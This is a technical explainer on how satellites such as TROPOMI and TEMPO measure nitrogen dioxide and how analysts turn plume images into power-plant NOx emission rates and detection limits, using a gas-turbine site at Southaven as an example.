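The random error in one TROPOMI slant column is a little over 0.5 × 10¹⁵. Van Geffen, Eskes and colleagues (2026) report in *Improved NO2 spectral fits for TROPOMI and OMI* that this error rose by about 10 percent in August 2019, when the operators shortened the pixels from 7.2 to 5.6 km. Since then it has grown by only about 0.002 × 10¹⁵ a year, so the instrument is degrading slowly. If the estimated error exceeds 2 × 10¹⁵, the software lowers the pixel's quality value to 0.15, far below the recommended minimum.

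NASA required a precision of 1 × 10¹⁵ in TEMPO's vertical column after averaging four pixels. In the scan that Nowlan and colleagues examined, the large majority of single pixels were more precise than that without averaging. V03 also had stripes of about ±0.5 × 10¹⁵, a common fault in detectors of this kind. Version 4 (V04) includes a correction for them.

With the invented atmosphere's sensitivity of 0.9, the imaginary 100 MW plant would raise the slant column by 0.45 × 10¹⁵, slightly less than the random error in one TROPOMI pixel. Averaging 25 independent observations would cut that error to a fifth, but it would not remove errors that repeat from day to day, such as a wrong surface brightness or a wrong height profile. The average must also include negative columns, which occur when noise outweighs a small amount of NO2, because deleting them as impossible would make clean places look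 polluted.

Comparisons with instruments on the ground show larger differences. S5P MPC VDAF's *Validation Summary*, from the service that checks TROPOMI's products, compares the tropospheric columns with those from 34 ground stations whose spectrometers scan the sky at several angles. TROPOMI's median bias is −28 percent. Its columns are 12 percent too high at clean sites, those below 2 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre, and 42 percent too low at highly polluted sites, those above 15 × 10¹⁵. Applying the averaging kernels to the ground data reduces the bias by a fifth, so the assumed height profile explains part of the bias.

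The typical scatter is 2.9 × 10¹⁵, about four times the mission's target of 0.7 × 10¹⁵. Some of this scatter probably arises because a ground instrument samples a narrow line through the air while the satellite averages over about 20 square kilometres.

Southaven's average before the Colossus 2 turbines started was 2.2 × 10¹⁵, close to the clean end of this range, so the 42 percent shortfall in dirty cities is a poor estimate of the error there. The satellite could still underestimate the column in a fresh plume, for the same reasons as at any single plant.

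### Which satellites cover which places?

TROPOMI flies in a polar orbit. The other three instruments in the table are geostationary, and each scans one region about once an hour in daylight.

| Instrument | Pixel size, km | Views per day | Local hours | Coverage | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TROPOMI | 3.5 × 5.5 directly below the satellite | 1, sometimes 2 | About 13:30 | Global | Operating; no settled extension beyond 2027 |
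| TEMPO | 2 × 4.75 at the centre of its view | Up to 12 | Daylight | North America, from Mexico City to the Canadian oil sands | Operating |
| GEMS | About 3.5 × 8 at Seoul | About 6 to 10, by season | Daylight | Asia, from India to Japan | Operating |
| Sentinel-4 | About 8 × 8 at 45° N | Hourly | Daylight | Europe and northern Africa | Validation scheduled for late 2026, with public data to follow |

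Pixels get larger towards the edge of the view. TROPOMI's pixels become as wide as 14 km, and TEMPO's range from about 8 square kilometres over Mexico City to 21 over the oil sands. Data from both instruments are free, and a quick version is available within about three hours of the measurement.

Sentinel-4 went into orbit on 1 July 2025. According to *Copernicus Sentinel-4* (Veihelmann, 2026), validation of its first products was due in late summer 2026 and of the rest in the last quarter. Its early maps look promising for isolated sources. *Sentinel-4 Level-2 First Impressions* (Loyola, 2026), for example, shows a plume from Benghazi, in Libya. But Sentinel-4's pixels have about three times the area of TROPOMI's, according to *S5P/TROPOMI highlights and synergies with the GEO Constellation* (Veefkind, 2026), so Europe will get more frequent but less detailed measurements.

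South America, sub-Saharan Africa, Australia, the Gulf states and most of Asian Russia have no geostationary coverage. At close to TROPOMI's resolution, they get one view a day, in the early afternoon, so a site under cloud at 13:30 has no usable measurement that day. Sentinel-5, launched in August 2025, is meant to add a global view at about 09:30, with pixels 7.5 km across. In *Copernicus Sentinel-5/UVNS*, Lindstrot (2026) expected validation to start in the third quarter of 2026.

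Hourly views give an analyst more chances to see through gaps in the clouds and more observations to average. Views from early and late in the day are less useful because TEMPO's fits are noisier then and less sensitive to the lowest air. Goldberg also found that more than 90 percent of American census tracts have more NO2 between 9 and 10 in the morning than between 1 and 2 in the afternoon, so a plant's plume is often harder to distinguish from the higher morning background.

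### Do the instruments and versions agree?

TEMPO and TROPOMI agree well when they measure the same places at the same time. Goldberg reports an R² of 0.89, meaning one instrument's values account for 89 percent of the variation in the other's. TEMPO V03 gave lower values than TROPOMI in rural areas and higher values in cities.

A known fault in V03 could explain part of the urban difference. The measured brightness was about 10 percent too high, which made clear scenes appear slightly cloudy. The software then corrected for cloud that wasn't there, and Nowlan and colleagues say this usually raises the NO2 column in polluted areas. V04 corrects the calibration and agrees more closely with TROPOMI in Goldberg's preliminary comparison.

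Aircraft measurements also favour the newer version. Liu and colleagues compared TEMPO with a spectrometer flown over American cities in 2023, and R² rose from 0.73 with V03 to 0.85 with V04. Agreement was weaker on the East Coast, where R² rose from 0.49 to 0.62. *Satellite detection of NO2 distributions using TROPOMI and TEMPO* (Acker, Holloway and Harkey, 2025) found that TEMPO agreed better than TROPOMI with US ground monitors, even with V03. Both satellites agreed best with monitors away from roads, where pollution is more even.

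An update to the data processing can look like a real change in nitrogen dioxide. According to Beirle and colleagues, a 2021 update to the cloud and surface calculations raised TROPOMI's columns by about 10 to 40 percent. KNMI has since reprocessed the early data, but the current record still contains several breaks. TEMIS's *TROPOMI NO2 data version overview* advises care with version 2.6.0, used from November 2023 to September 2024, because a change in the cloud software had unintended effects on the air mass factor. Version 2.7.1 then introduced a new map of surface brightness, and the record has another break there.

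The latest break dates from 22 November 2025, when version 2.9.1 began to exclude wavelengths from 428 to 433 nanometres, where the spectral fit was poor. In their 2026 paper, van Geffen and colleagues put the average effect on the tropospheric column over land at about ±0.12 × 10¹⁵. That is small for air-quality research, but a quarter of what the imaginary plant would add. KNMI plans to reprocess the whole mission in 2027.

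TEMPO's data record has a break on 17 September 2025, when V04 replaced V03. NASA now keeps V03 only for comparison and tells users to analyse V04. The team began reprocessing the older measurements in January 2026 and expected to finish by January 2027. Until then, a before-and-after study of a plant that started up in 2025 could mix the two versions. Analysts can guard against this by using only reprocessed data or by checking whether NO2 rose by the same amount over nearby land that the plume does not reach.

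## How is a plume turned into an emission rate?

A satellite map gives the mass of NO2 above each patch of ground at one moment, whereas an emission rate is a mass per hour. To get a rate, analysts multiply the mass in each kilometre of the plume by the wind speed. If each kilometre holds 10 kg of NO2 and the wind blows at 18 km/h, then 180 kg of NO2 crosses any line across the plume every hour. They must then add the NO, which the satellite doesn't measure, and the NOx that chemical reactions have already removed. Together, these corrections can more than double the result.

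### How the gas changes downwind

Krol, van Stratum and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating NOx stack plume emissions using a high-resolution atmospheric chemistry model*, simulated the plumes of four large sources that emit 95 percent of their NOx as NO. The mixture reaches a steady state when ozone turns NO into NO2 as fast as sunlight turns NO2 back into NO:

J × [NO2] = k × [NO] × [O3]

Here J is the fraction of NO2 that sunlight splits each second, k is the rate constant for NO reacting with ozone, and the brackets denote concentrations. Since NOx is the sum of NO and NO2, it follows that

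[NOx] ÷ [NO2] = 1 + J ÷ (k × [O3])

Beirle and colleagues calculate J from the height of the Sun and k from the air temperature, and take the ozone concentration from a model. With the Sun 30 degrees from overhead, air at 25 °C and 50 parts per billion of ozone, J is 0.0086 per second and k × [O3] is 0.023 per second, so the ratio is 1.37. With half as much ozone, it would be 1.74. Across the 1,139 sources in their catalog the ratio is 1.38 ± 0.10. This figure applies only to clear skies around midday, when the satellite passes.

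At 50 parts per billion of ozone, a lone molecule of NO would last about 43 seconds. In a plume the conversion takes far longer, because the exhaust soon runs short of ozone and the reaction has to wait for turbulence to mix in more air. Kuhlmann, Koene and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal variability of NOx emissions from power plants*, describe this delay with a formula fitted to a detailed simulation of Jänschwalde, a German power plant:

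[NOx] ÷ [NO2] = 1.31 + 1.6 × exp(−t ÷ 1,638 seconds)

The ratio of NOx to NO2 is 2.2 after 17 minutes and 1.6 after 50 minutes. The formula can't hold at the stack, where exhaust that is 95 percent NO has a ratio of 20. The simulation covered only two days in May 2018, because such detailed models take a lot of computing power.

Meanwhile the plume loses NOx, mainly because a reactive molecule called hydroxyl turns NO2 into nitric acid. Analysts usually treat the loss as exponential. After time t, the fraction of NOx left is exp(−t ÷ τ), where τ is the lifetime, so 37 percent remains after one lifetime. In *Variability of nitrogen oxide emission fluxes and lifetimes*, Lange, Richter and Burrows (2022) used two years of TROPOMI data to estimate typical lifetimes of about 2 hours at low latitudes and 4 to 6 hours at higher ones. Beirle and colleagues use the Lange team's curve of lifetime against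 latitude, which gives 3.0 hours at the latitude of Memphis.

The lifetime at an individual plant can differ greatly from this curve. Beirle and colleagues cite an estimate of only 1.5 hours for the Colstrip plant in Montana. The amount of hydroxyl depends on other pollutants and on the NOx itself, so lifetimes vary even between places at the same latitude. Beirle and colleagues assign the lifetime an uncertainty of 50 percent.

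### Measuring the flow across the plume

The cross-sectional flux method is the calculation from the opening paragraph with both chemical corrections added. Kuhlmann and colleagues write it as

Q = (f ÷ D) × u × q, with D = exp(−x ÷ (u × τ))

Q is the emission rate, u is the wind speed, and q is the line density, the mass of NO2 per kilometre of plume. f is the ratio of NOx to NO2, and D is the fraction of NOx that remains at distance x from the stack.

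To find q, they take the NO2 columns in a strip reaching 30 km downwind and 40 km to either side, plot them against distance across the wind, and fit a bell curve plus a sloping straight line. The line represents the background, and the area under the bell curve is q. They then add the fitted plume to the height profile in the TROPOMI data, recalculate the columns and fit again. In one example, this raised the columns at the centre of the plume by 30 to 40 percent.

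The calculation needs the wind speed at the plume's height, where the wind is usually faster than at the ground. Kuhlmann and colleagues average a weather model's winds over heights from 170 to 990 metres, with about half the weight between 310 and 470 metres. They discard days with wind below 2 metres per second, because a small error is then a large fraction of the wind speed and their chemical corrections become very large. They also discard fits in which the bell is too wide or its centre is more than 10 km from the expected line, because those curves probably fit something other than the plume.

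Gauld and colleagues use a simpler version that doesn't require choosing a lifetime. They calculate the emission rate at many distances downwind, using the fixed ratio of 1.38, and average only the highest fifth of the results. The calculated rate is too low close to the stack, because much of the NO hasn't yet become NO2, and too low far away, because the NOx has been disappearing. The highest values therefore come from the middle of the plume. Gauld and colleagues estimate that the random error for a single satellite pass is more than 50 percent in some cases, mostly because of the wind.

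### A plant emitting 400 kg an hour

The formula can also predict the column that a plant with a known emission rate would add. Suppose a plant emits 400 kg of NOx an hour and the wind blows at 5 metres per second (18 km/h). That is about what 430 MW of turbines like the untreated ones at Southaven would emit, at 0.93 kg/MWh.

Each kilometre of the plume then contains 400 ÷ 18, or 22 kg, of NOx. Dividing by 1.38 gives 16 kg of NO2. If the plume fits inside one row of TROPOMI pixels, each 5.5 km across the wind, that 16 kg is averaged over 5.5 square kilometres, which gives 2.9 kg per square kilometre. A column of 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre weighs 0.76 kg per square kilometre, so the plant adds about 4 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre.

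A plant emitting 47 kg an hour would add about 0.45 × 10¹⁵, roughly a ninth as much. Gauld and colleagues calculated that rate from the permit limits for the 41 permanent turbines planned at Southaven, all of which would have SCR.

Both results are optimistic because they assume a steady plant and a steady wind, a plume that stays within one row of pixels, NOx already at its midday ratio, no chemical loss, and a satellite that measures the true column. A plume spread evenly over two rows would add half as much to each pixel. If the wind blew along the pixel's long side, the same gas would cross a strip 3.5 km wide and add about 6 × 10¹⁵. A wind of 10 metres per second would halve the column, and a wind of 2.5 metres per second would double it.

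The table repeats the calculation for the 400 kg/h plant with the Jänschwalde formula and a lifetime of 2.5 hours, as Kuhlmann and colleagues do. The last column is the emission rate an analyst would calculate from the same plume with the fixed ratio of 1.38 and no correction for chemical loss.

| Distance downwind | Time since emission | NOx ÷ NO2 | NOx remaining | Added column, 10¹⁵ | Calculated rate, kg/h |
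|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 17 minutes | 2.18 | 89% | 2.2 | 227 |
| 15 km | 50 minutes | 1.57 | 72% | 2.4 | 252 |
| 30 km | 100 minutes | 1.35 | 51% | 2.0 | 210 |

The added NO2 column is highest about 14 km from the stack, but even there it is only about 60 percent of the simple prediction. By the time most of the NO has become NO2, more than a quarter of the NOx has been lost. Using measurements from the middle of the plume therefore reduces the errors from unconverted NO and lost NOx but doesn't remove them. In this example, an analyst using those measurements would report about 250 kg/h for a plant emitting 400 kg/h.

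These figures may be too pessimistic for a plant of this size. The simulated Jänschwalde emitted NOx at a rate of 18,000 tonnes a year, or about 2,050 kg/h. A plume with a fifth as much NO would use up less of the ozone around it, so its ratio would probably approach the steady value sooner.

### Fitting the whole length of the plume

If the lifetime is uncertain, an analyst can try to measure it from the plume. In *Variability of nitrogen oxide lifetimes and emission fluxes estimated by Sentinel-5P observations*, Lange and colleagues align the images with the wind, average them, and add up the NO2 across the wind at each distance from the source. This gives a curve of line density from upwind to far downwind. The curve rises near the stack, peaks, and decays as the NOx disappears.

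Without any blurring, the curve downwind of the stack would be

line density = background + Q ÷ (f × u) × exp(−x ÷ (u × τ))

The size of the pixels and errors in the wind smear out the sharp rise at the stack, so analysts blur the exponential with a bell curve before fitting it. They call the resulting shape an exponentially modified Gaussian. The fit gives the distance over which the plume decays and the total mass of NO2 in it, which together determine the emission rate:

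τ = decay distance ÷ u, and Q = f × total NO2 ÷ τ

If the plume from the 400 kg/h plant had a lifetime of 3 hours and a NOx-to-NO2 ratio of 1.38, it would decay over 54 km and hold a total of 870 kg of NO2. Dividing 54 km by the wind speed of 18 km/h gives the 3-hour lifetime, and 1.38 × 870 kg ÷ 3 hours gives the emission rate of 400 kg/h.

The fit works only on a long plume uncontaminated by other sources, which is a serious drawback for a modest plant near a city. Another source 40 km downwind makes the plume appear to decay too slowly, so the estimated lifetime is too long. The formula also uses a single ratio of NOx to NO2 for the whole plume, although the ratio changes most in the first half hour. Gauld and colleagues report that Beaudry, Zhu and Cohen (2026) found the lifetime and the ratio to be important sources of error when they applied a fit of this kind to American power plants.

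Analysts developed the method for averages over months or years, but TEMPO's hourly images make shorter periods possible. In slides from May 2026, researchers at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) showed that the fit can work on hourly TEMPO data. They tested it on a simulated atmosphere, where they knew the true emissions. Next, they plan to compare the method with stack readings from American power plants (NOAA, 2026).

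### Turning the images to face the wind

Averaging many images reduces the noise, which varies from image to image and partly cancels, but it also blurs the plume because the wind carries it in a different direction each day. Wind rotation avoids this blurring. Before averaging, the analyst rotates each image around the stack until the wind points the same way in all of them, for example to the right, so that the plume falls on the same part of every image.

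The wind direction has to be fairly accurate. An error of 15 degrees moves the expected plume sideways by about 5 km, a full TROPOMI pixel, at 20 km from the plant. Light winds often change direction within an hour or two. Gauld and colleagues leave TEMPO images with wind below 3 metres per second out of their two-week averages.

Around an isolated plant, the background in a rotated average is nearly uniform, and the analyst can estimate it from the upwind side. In a city, rotation also moves the other sources. For example, a port 10 km north of the plant is spread around a circle of 10 km radius centered on the plant. If the wind usually blows from the south, most of the port's NO2 appears on the downwind side, where it could be mistaken for the plant's plume.

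Gauld and colleagues handle this at Southaven by computing a rotated average from before the turbines arrived, scaling it to match the later upwind columns, and subtracting it. This works well if the winds in the two periods are similar. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, devised a test for when the winds differ. They paired images from three years by date and hour and rotated each set using a single year's winds. The port in the example would then appear in the same place in every year's average and cancel when one year's average is subtracted from another's. A new plant's plume would line up only with the winds that carried it. They found this pattern at Southaven.

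### Mapping where the flow increases

The flux divergence method doesn't require an analyst to choose a plume or know where the plant is. At each point on the map, the analyst multiplies the column V by the wind w to get the flux, the amount of gas flowing past. Where more gas flows out than in, something must be adding it. In a steady state,

divergence of (w × V) = emissions − chemical loss

In the later version, which Beirle and colleagues call advection, the analyst multiplies the wind speed by the rate at which the NO2 column changes with distance downwind. Suppose the column rises by 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre, or 0.76 kg per square kilometre, over 5 km while the wind blows at 18 km/h. The air is then gaining 0.76 × 18 ÷ 5, or about 2.8 kg of NO2 per square kilometre per hour. The two versions give almost the same maps because they differ only by a term for places where the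 wind converges or spreads out, which averages to nearly zero over time.

Using the slope removes any uniform background, however polluted, because a uniform background has no slope. It also makes a plant appear as a compact peak at its own location rather than as a long plume. But small random differences between neighbouring pixels also produce slopes, so the method needs data averaged over a long period. Beirle and colleagues averaged TROPOMI data from May 2018 to November 2021 for the second version of their catalog.

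To calculate an emission rate, they add up the advection within 15 km of the source, after correcting the columns for the plume's height and converting NO2 to NOx. They then correct for the NOx lost before it leaves the circle:

emission rate = exp(15 km ÷ (w × τ)) × (sum of advection × area)

At a wind speed of 5 metres per second, the gas takes 50 minutes to travel 15 km. If its lifetime is 3 hours, the sum must be multiplied by 1.32 to correct for the gas lost to decay on the way. For the 400 kg/h plant, the sum would be about 300 kg/h before this correction. The correction factor rises to 2.0 at 2 metres per second, the lowest wind speed used for the catalog. For the sources in the catalog, it is typically 1.40 ± 0.24.

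A circle of 15 km is large enough to contain the whole peak and small enough to separate many neighbouring sources, but the estimate also includes NOx from any other source inside the circle, such as a motorway or a cement works.

Hills cause a different problem, because the polluted layer changes depth when the wind carries it up or down a slope. This changes the column even though nothing has been emitted. Beirle and colleagues added a correction for this effect. Tehran, which lies close to high mountains, was almost invisible on the uncorrected map but had the highest advection in the world on the corrected one.

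The steady-state assumption is also weak in the morning, when a plume may still be growing from hour to hour. TEMPO can measure this growth. *Hourly Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Estimated From TEMPO* (Sun, Saju and colleagues, 2025) added the hourly change in the column to the calculation. The estimates then followed the stack readings more closely at ten of the fourteen American plants studied.

### How close are the estimates to stack data?

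Stack readings from continuous emission monitoring systems (CEMS) and official emission reports provide a direct check on emission rates estimated from plumes. *Catalog of NOx emissions from point sources* (Beirle, Borger and colleagues, 2021) was the first TROPOMI catalog and listed 451 sources. Its successor appeared in 2023.

| Estimate | Satellite | Plants compared | Average difference from reported emissions |
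|---|---|---|---|
| Beirle and colleagues, first catalog | TROPOMI | US plants | Low, by up to a factor of 8 |
| Beirle and colleagues, second catalog | TROPOMI | 41 US sites away from large cities | 22% low |
| Beirle and colleagues, second catalog | TROPOMI | 6 German sites away from large cities | 17% low |
| Sun and colleagues | TEMPO | 14 US plants | 75% low |
| Beaudry, Zhu and Cohen | TEMPO | Large US plants | About 30% low |
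| Gauld and colleagues, before calibration | TEMPO | 7 US plants | 44% low |
| Kuhlmann and colleagues, plume chemistry | TROPOMI | 18 European and US plants | 9% high |
| Kuhlmann and colleagues, global model chemistry | TROPOMI | The same 18 plants | 31% low |

The second catalog improved on the first through three corrections that multiply together, roughly tripling the emission estimates. Newer data processing raised the columns by 10 to 40 percent, the correction for plume height raised them by a further 61 percent on average, and the lifetime correction added another 40 percent. The first catalog had omitted the lifetime correction because the team thought it would be small for a single plant. The team's earlier work around Riyadh had assumed a lifetime of 4 hours, but later evidence suggested shorter ones.

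The estimates are within about 20 percent of reported emissions on average, but those for individual plants can be further off. Across the 41 American sites, the correlation between estimated and reported emissions was 0.64, so the reported figures account for about 40 percent of the variation in the estimates. At the six German sites, the correlation was 0.96. When Beirle and colleagues included German sites near cities, the average estimate changed from 17 percent too low to 14 percent too high, probably because traffic emissions inside the 15 km circle more than made up for the missing NOx.

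The second catalog is better at tracking change at one site. Its estimate for Niederaußem and Neurath, two German lignite plants that it can't separate, falls from 1.2 kg a second in 2018 to 0.5 in 2020, and the German register shows a similar drop. The Navajo coal plant in the United States closed at the end of 2019, and the estimate for its location falls almost to zero in 2020. A constant error in the lifetime or the air mass factor would change both years' estimates by the same percentage, so the percentage change between them can be right even if the totals are wrong.

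### Does the satellite estimate follow the seasons?

Kuhlmann and colleagues tested shorter-term changes in emissions at eighteen coal-fired plants, six in Europe and twelve in the United States, using TROPOMI data for 2021. They had daily stack readings for the American plants but only annual totals for the European ones, which they spread over the year in proportion to electricity output. The European comparison is weaker because a plant's emissions per megawatt-hour may also change during the year.

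Cloud and neighbouring sources made many satellite passes unusable, leaving between 38 and 170 per plant. Only 12 percent of the valid European estimates and 16 percent of the American ones came from winter. At the Kozienice plant in Poland, a single wrong estimate in January distorted the monthly comparison.

Satellite estimates usually rose and fell with reported emissions at plants whose emissions changed a lot. At four such plants in the United States, reported monthly emissions accounted for 51 to 84 percent of the variation in the satellite estimates. At Jänschwalde the figure was about 30 percent, mainly because emissions there hardly varied, so noise made up more of the variation. Monthly averages were much more reliable than estimates from individual passes.

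Kuhlmann and colleagues' monthly estimates for the Miami Fort power plant in Ohio followed the seasonal pattern closely but were 64 percent too high on average. The plant's emissions were very low from May to October, and on many summer days the plume was too faint to detect. Those days were left out of the averages instead of lowering them, so periods when the plant was emitting heavily were overrepresented. Other sources nearby raised the estimates further.

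The study also compared two ways of correcting for chemistry. The local correction uses the Jänschwalde formula and a lifetime of 2.5 hours at every plant. The global correction comes from a chemistry model with cells of 2 by 2.5 degrees, more than 200 km from north to south. The model mixes a plant's exhaust through a whole cell at once, so there is always enough ozone to react with the NO. In the model, the ratio of NOx to NO2 averages about 1.4, and the lifetime of NOx is about 5 hours in summer and longer in winter.

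Using the same images, the local correction gave estimates 58 percent higher than the global one and closer to the reported emissions. Its average error was 9 percent when Kuhlmann and colleagues compared the estimates with the combined emissions of each plant and the large industrial sources within 30 km. Compared with the emissions of the named plant alone, the estimates were 34 percent too high.

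Overlapping plumes are especially hard to handle because the correction for lost NOx depends on how long the gas has been in the air. On one day, the satellite measured the plume from the Hunter plant in Utah together with the plume from the Huntington plant, about 25 km to the north. Huntington's NOx had been in the air for less time and less of it had been lost, but the calculation treated all the NOx as if it were as old as Hunter's. The estimate was equivalent to 36,700 tonnes a year, about twice the two plants' combined emissions.

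### Why do the errors differ so much?

Three or four moderate errors can together make an estimate too low by a factor of three, because their effects multiply. In the 400 kg/h example, ignoring the plume chemistry reduces the calculated rate to about 250 kg/h. If the analyst also leaves out the typical correction of 1.61 for the height of the plume, the result is about 155 kg/h, or 39 percent of the true rate. Using the older TROPOMI columns would lower it further.

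Different methods also use different parts of the plume, so no single ratio of NOx to NO2 suits them all. *Analyzing nitrogen dioxide to nitrogen oxide scaling factors*, a summary from the Finnish Meteorological Institute, reports that the best factor depends on the method and is well above the values used in earlier studies. For 15 km downwind, Kuhlmann and colleagues use a typical ratio of 1.70 and a loss correction of 1.58, while the second catalog uses 1.38 and 1.34. Their two corrections multiplied together are 45 percent higher than the catalog's. Their final estimates are about 70 percent higher, so chemistry explains much, but not all, of the difference.

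For TEMPO, the choice of column data also matters. Sun and colleagues, who used version 3 of the data, attribute their fourfold shortfall to errors in the NO2 columns and in the ratio of NOx to NO2 near strong sources. Beaudry and colleagues fitted the whole plume, using columns up to 25 percent higher than version 4 near strong sources. Gauld and colleagues argue that these higher columns explain why Beaudry's result differs from theirs. Beaudry's estimates were about 70 percent of the true rate, and dividing that by 1.25 gives 56 percent, which matches Gauld's result. The match may be partly coincidence, since 25 percent is the largest difference between the two sets of columns and the methods also differ. No one has yet run all three methods on the same plants and columns, which would be the obvious way to separate the causes.

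The second TROPOMI catalog still has several known errors that lower its estimates. Some of the NO may not have turned into NO2 within 15 km. Aircraft measurements suggest that this lowers the estimates by about 2 percent in summer, but the effect could reach 24 percent in spring and autumn when ozone is low. Light also travels sideways through the air, so some of the light in a plume pixel has passed beside the plume instead of through it. For a plume 1 km wide, this can lower the column in a TROPOMI pixel by up to 30 percent, though summing over the circle recovers part of the loss. An error in the wind direction always lowers the calculated flux, by an estimated 3 percent at Riyadh and more where winds are light. Beirle and colleagues estimate that such errors together lower the results by up to about 40 percent, enough to explain the remaining shortfall of around 20 percent.

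Applying these corrections to a captive gas plant adds another uncertainty. The 18 plants that Kuhlmann and colleagues studied emitted between about 760 and 2,900 kg/h on average. A gas plant emitting 100 kg/h would use up much less ozone, so a correction developed for big coal plants could overestimate its emissions. None of the 18 plants is small enough to test how large that error would be.

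## How much must a plant emit to be detected?

A plant must usually emit about 400 kg of NOx an hour for TROPOMI to detect it, or about 110 kg an hour over a bright, cloudless desert. Two teams reached 400 kg/h by different methods, but the figure is less firm than their agreement suggests because they defined it differently. One team's figure is a cut-off on a map averaged over three and a half years, and the other's is the emission rate that gives an even chance of seeing a plume on a single pass. A smaller plant may still be detectable if the analyst knows where to look and can wait for more measurements.

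### A cut-off chosen by eye

In *Pinpointing Nitrogen Oxide Emissions from Space*, Beirle's team put the detection limit at 0.11 kg per second (396 kg/h), falling to 0.03 kg per second (108 kg/h) in ideal conditions like those in Riyadh.

Beirle and colleagues kept both limits for their second catalog after inspecting some examples by eye and judging that the limits still made sense. They apply the lower limit where the ground reflects more than 8 percent of the light at 440 nanometres, and the higher limit everywhere else. They did not set either limit by counting how many known plants the method finds at each emission rate.

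In the second catalog, 0.11 kg per second also corresponds to only about half the satellite signal that it did in 2019, because newer data processing and the correction for plume height have roughly doubled the emission rate that the team calculates from a given signal. The newer maps are less noisy, which may justify keeping the same number, but the only check was the inspection by eye.

The team compares the limit with its own estimates, which averaged 22 percent below the reported emissions at American sites. A typical American plant would therefore have to emit about 500 kg/h for the team's estimate to reach 400 kg/h.

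### The odds on a single pass

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Global variability in the detectability of power plant NO2 plumes from space*, measured how often plumes are visible. They gathered TROPOMI observations over more than 6,000 of the world's highest-emitting power plants and wrote an algorithm that labels plumes and assigns them to their sources with 98 percent accuracy. For 500 American plants they also had hourly CEMS readings, so they could compare the satellite measurements with the stack's emissions at the time. They then trained a machine-learning model to predict from 25 variables whether a plume would be visible.

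On average, a plant emitting about 400 kg/h had a 50 percent chance of being detected. The detection rate ranged from under 20 percent to over 60 percent, depending on conditions. Of the 25 variables, the emission rate, the brightness of the ground, the wind speed and the satellite's viewing angle explained much of the variation.

The physics of the measurement probably explains the last three. A faster wind thins the plume, and bright ground makes gas near the surface easier to detect. The viewing angle matters partly because TROPOMI's pixels widen from 3.5 km directly below the satellite to 14 km at the edge of its view. For a plume from a 400 kg/h plant that blows north at 5 metres per second and fits inside one pixel's width, the simple calculation without chemical losses gives an increase of 6 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre in a pixel directly below the satellite, but only 1.5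 × 10¹⁵ in one at the edge.

The model's predictions are useful but far from certain. Its AUC is above 0.8, which means that, given one observation with a visible plume and one without, it scores the one with the plume higher more than four times in five. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predicted plumes that are real with the share of real plumes that it predicts, is above 0.65 out of a maximum of 1.

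Instrument noise is probably not the main reason for the misses at 400 kg/h. If we allow for chemistry and the usual underestimate of gas near the ground, a plant emitting at that rate would raise TROPOMI's reported column by about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ molecules/cm² at 15 km downwind. That is three times the random error in one pixel, and the plume covers several pixels. An uneven background, broken cloud or a plume split between two rows of pixels could each interfere with detection more than noise does.

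If satellite passes were independent, a plant with a 50 percent chance of detection on each pass would have a 94 percent chance of being detected at least once in four passes. At 20 percent per pass, the chance would be 89 percent after ten passes. Real passes are not fully independent, because some conditions, such as dark ground or a neighbouring factory, persist from one pass to the next. False alarms also accumulate. If 2 percent of the labels were wrong, a site with a hundred passes would have about two wrong labels, so one apparent plume in a year would be weak evidence that a plant was running.

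Single images soon become unreliable as emissions fall below 400 kg/h. Kuhlmann and colleagues show an image of the Miami Fort plant in Ohio on a day when its reported emissions were about 260 kg/h, equivalent to 2,300 tonnes a year. The wind speed was 5 metres per second, and no plume was visible. The software still fitted a curve to the data, but the fit failed their quality checks.

### How many clear passes would a 100 kg/h plant need?

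Averaging images reduces random error in proportion to the square root of their number, so four images halve it and a hundred cut it to a tenth. The plume's signal is roughly proportional to the emission rate, so a plant that emits half as much needs four times as many images to be detected.

Based on the 400 kg/h example, scaled down with its chemical losses, a plant emitting 100 kg/h in a wind of 5 metres per second would add about 0.6 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre at 15 km downwind. TROPOMI's standard columns, which are not corrected for the plume's height, would include only about 0.37 × 10¹⁵ of this.

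An analyst makes a wind-rotated average and checks whether the column at that distance exceeds the background by three times the random error. Noise alone would produce so large an excess about once in 740 tries. The number of images needed is

N = (3 × σ ÷ S)²

S is the plume's signal and σ is the scatter from one image to the next in a single pixel. Instrument noise alone makes σ about 0.5 × 10¹⁵. The background also changes from day to day, so the table includes two larger assumed values, 1.0 × 10¹⁵ for ordinary countryside and 2.0 × 10¹⁵ near a city.

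| Emission rate | Very clean air (σ = 0.5) | Countryside (σ = 1.0) | Near a city (σ = 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 kg/h | 1 pass | 4 passes | 16 passes |
| 200 kg/h | 4 | 16 | 65 |
| 100 kg/h | 16 | 65 | 260 |
| 50 kg/h | 65 | 260 | 1,040 |

The top row is consistent with Huang and Wang's 50% chance of detection in a single pass. Based on the countryside column, Miami Fort, at 260 kg/h, would have needed about ten passes to be detected, so it is not surprising that it did not show up in one image.

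Kuhlmann and colleagues had 38 to 170 usable passes a year for each plant. At that rate, collecting 65 passes would take between five and twenty months. Collecting the 260 passes needed for a 100 kg/h plant near a city would take from a year and a half to almost seven years, and few plants or cities stay the same for that long. Doubling the wind speed halves the signal and quadruples the number of passes needed. An analyst who combines several pixels along the plume needs fewer passes, as long as the errors in those pixels are independent.

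### Why more images eventually stop helping

The table assumes that every error changes at random from one image to the next. Some do not. If the software has the wrong brightness for a patch of ground, it gets the column wrong there every day. A fixed error b combines with the random error like this:

total error = √(σ² ÷ N + b²)

If b is only 0.1 × 10¹⁵, the 100 kg/h plant in the countryside needs about 180 passes instead of 65. The signal from a plant emitting less than about 80 kg/h never reaches three times the total error, however many images the analyst adds. If b is 0.2 × 10¹⁵, that minimum rises to about 160 kg/h.

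Rotating the satellite measurements to a common wind direction lowers the smallest emission rate that can be detected, because it helps separate a plume, which moves with the wind, from errors caused by badly mapped ground, which stay in place. Subtracting the average measured before the plant opened lowers this limit further.

If an error multiplies the whole signal, as a wrong height for the gas does, the plume still appears in the average but the emission rate is wrong. Kuhlmann and colleagues allow for both this kind of error and the kind that averages out in their monthly and annual rates. They assign each pass a 30 percent error because emissions at that moment may differ from the average, and this error shrinks as passes accumulate. They then add a 10 percent error that does not shrink.

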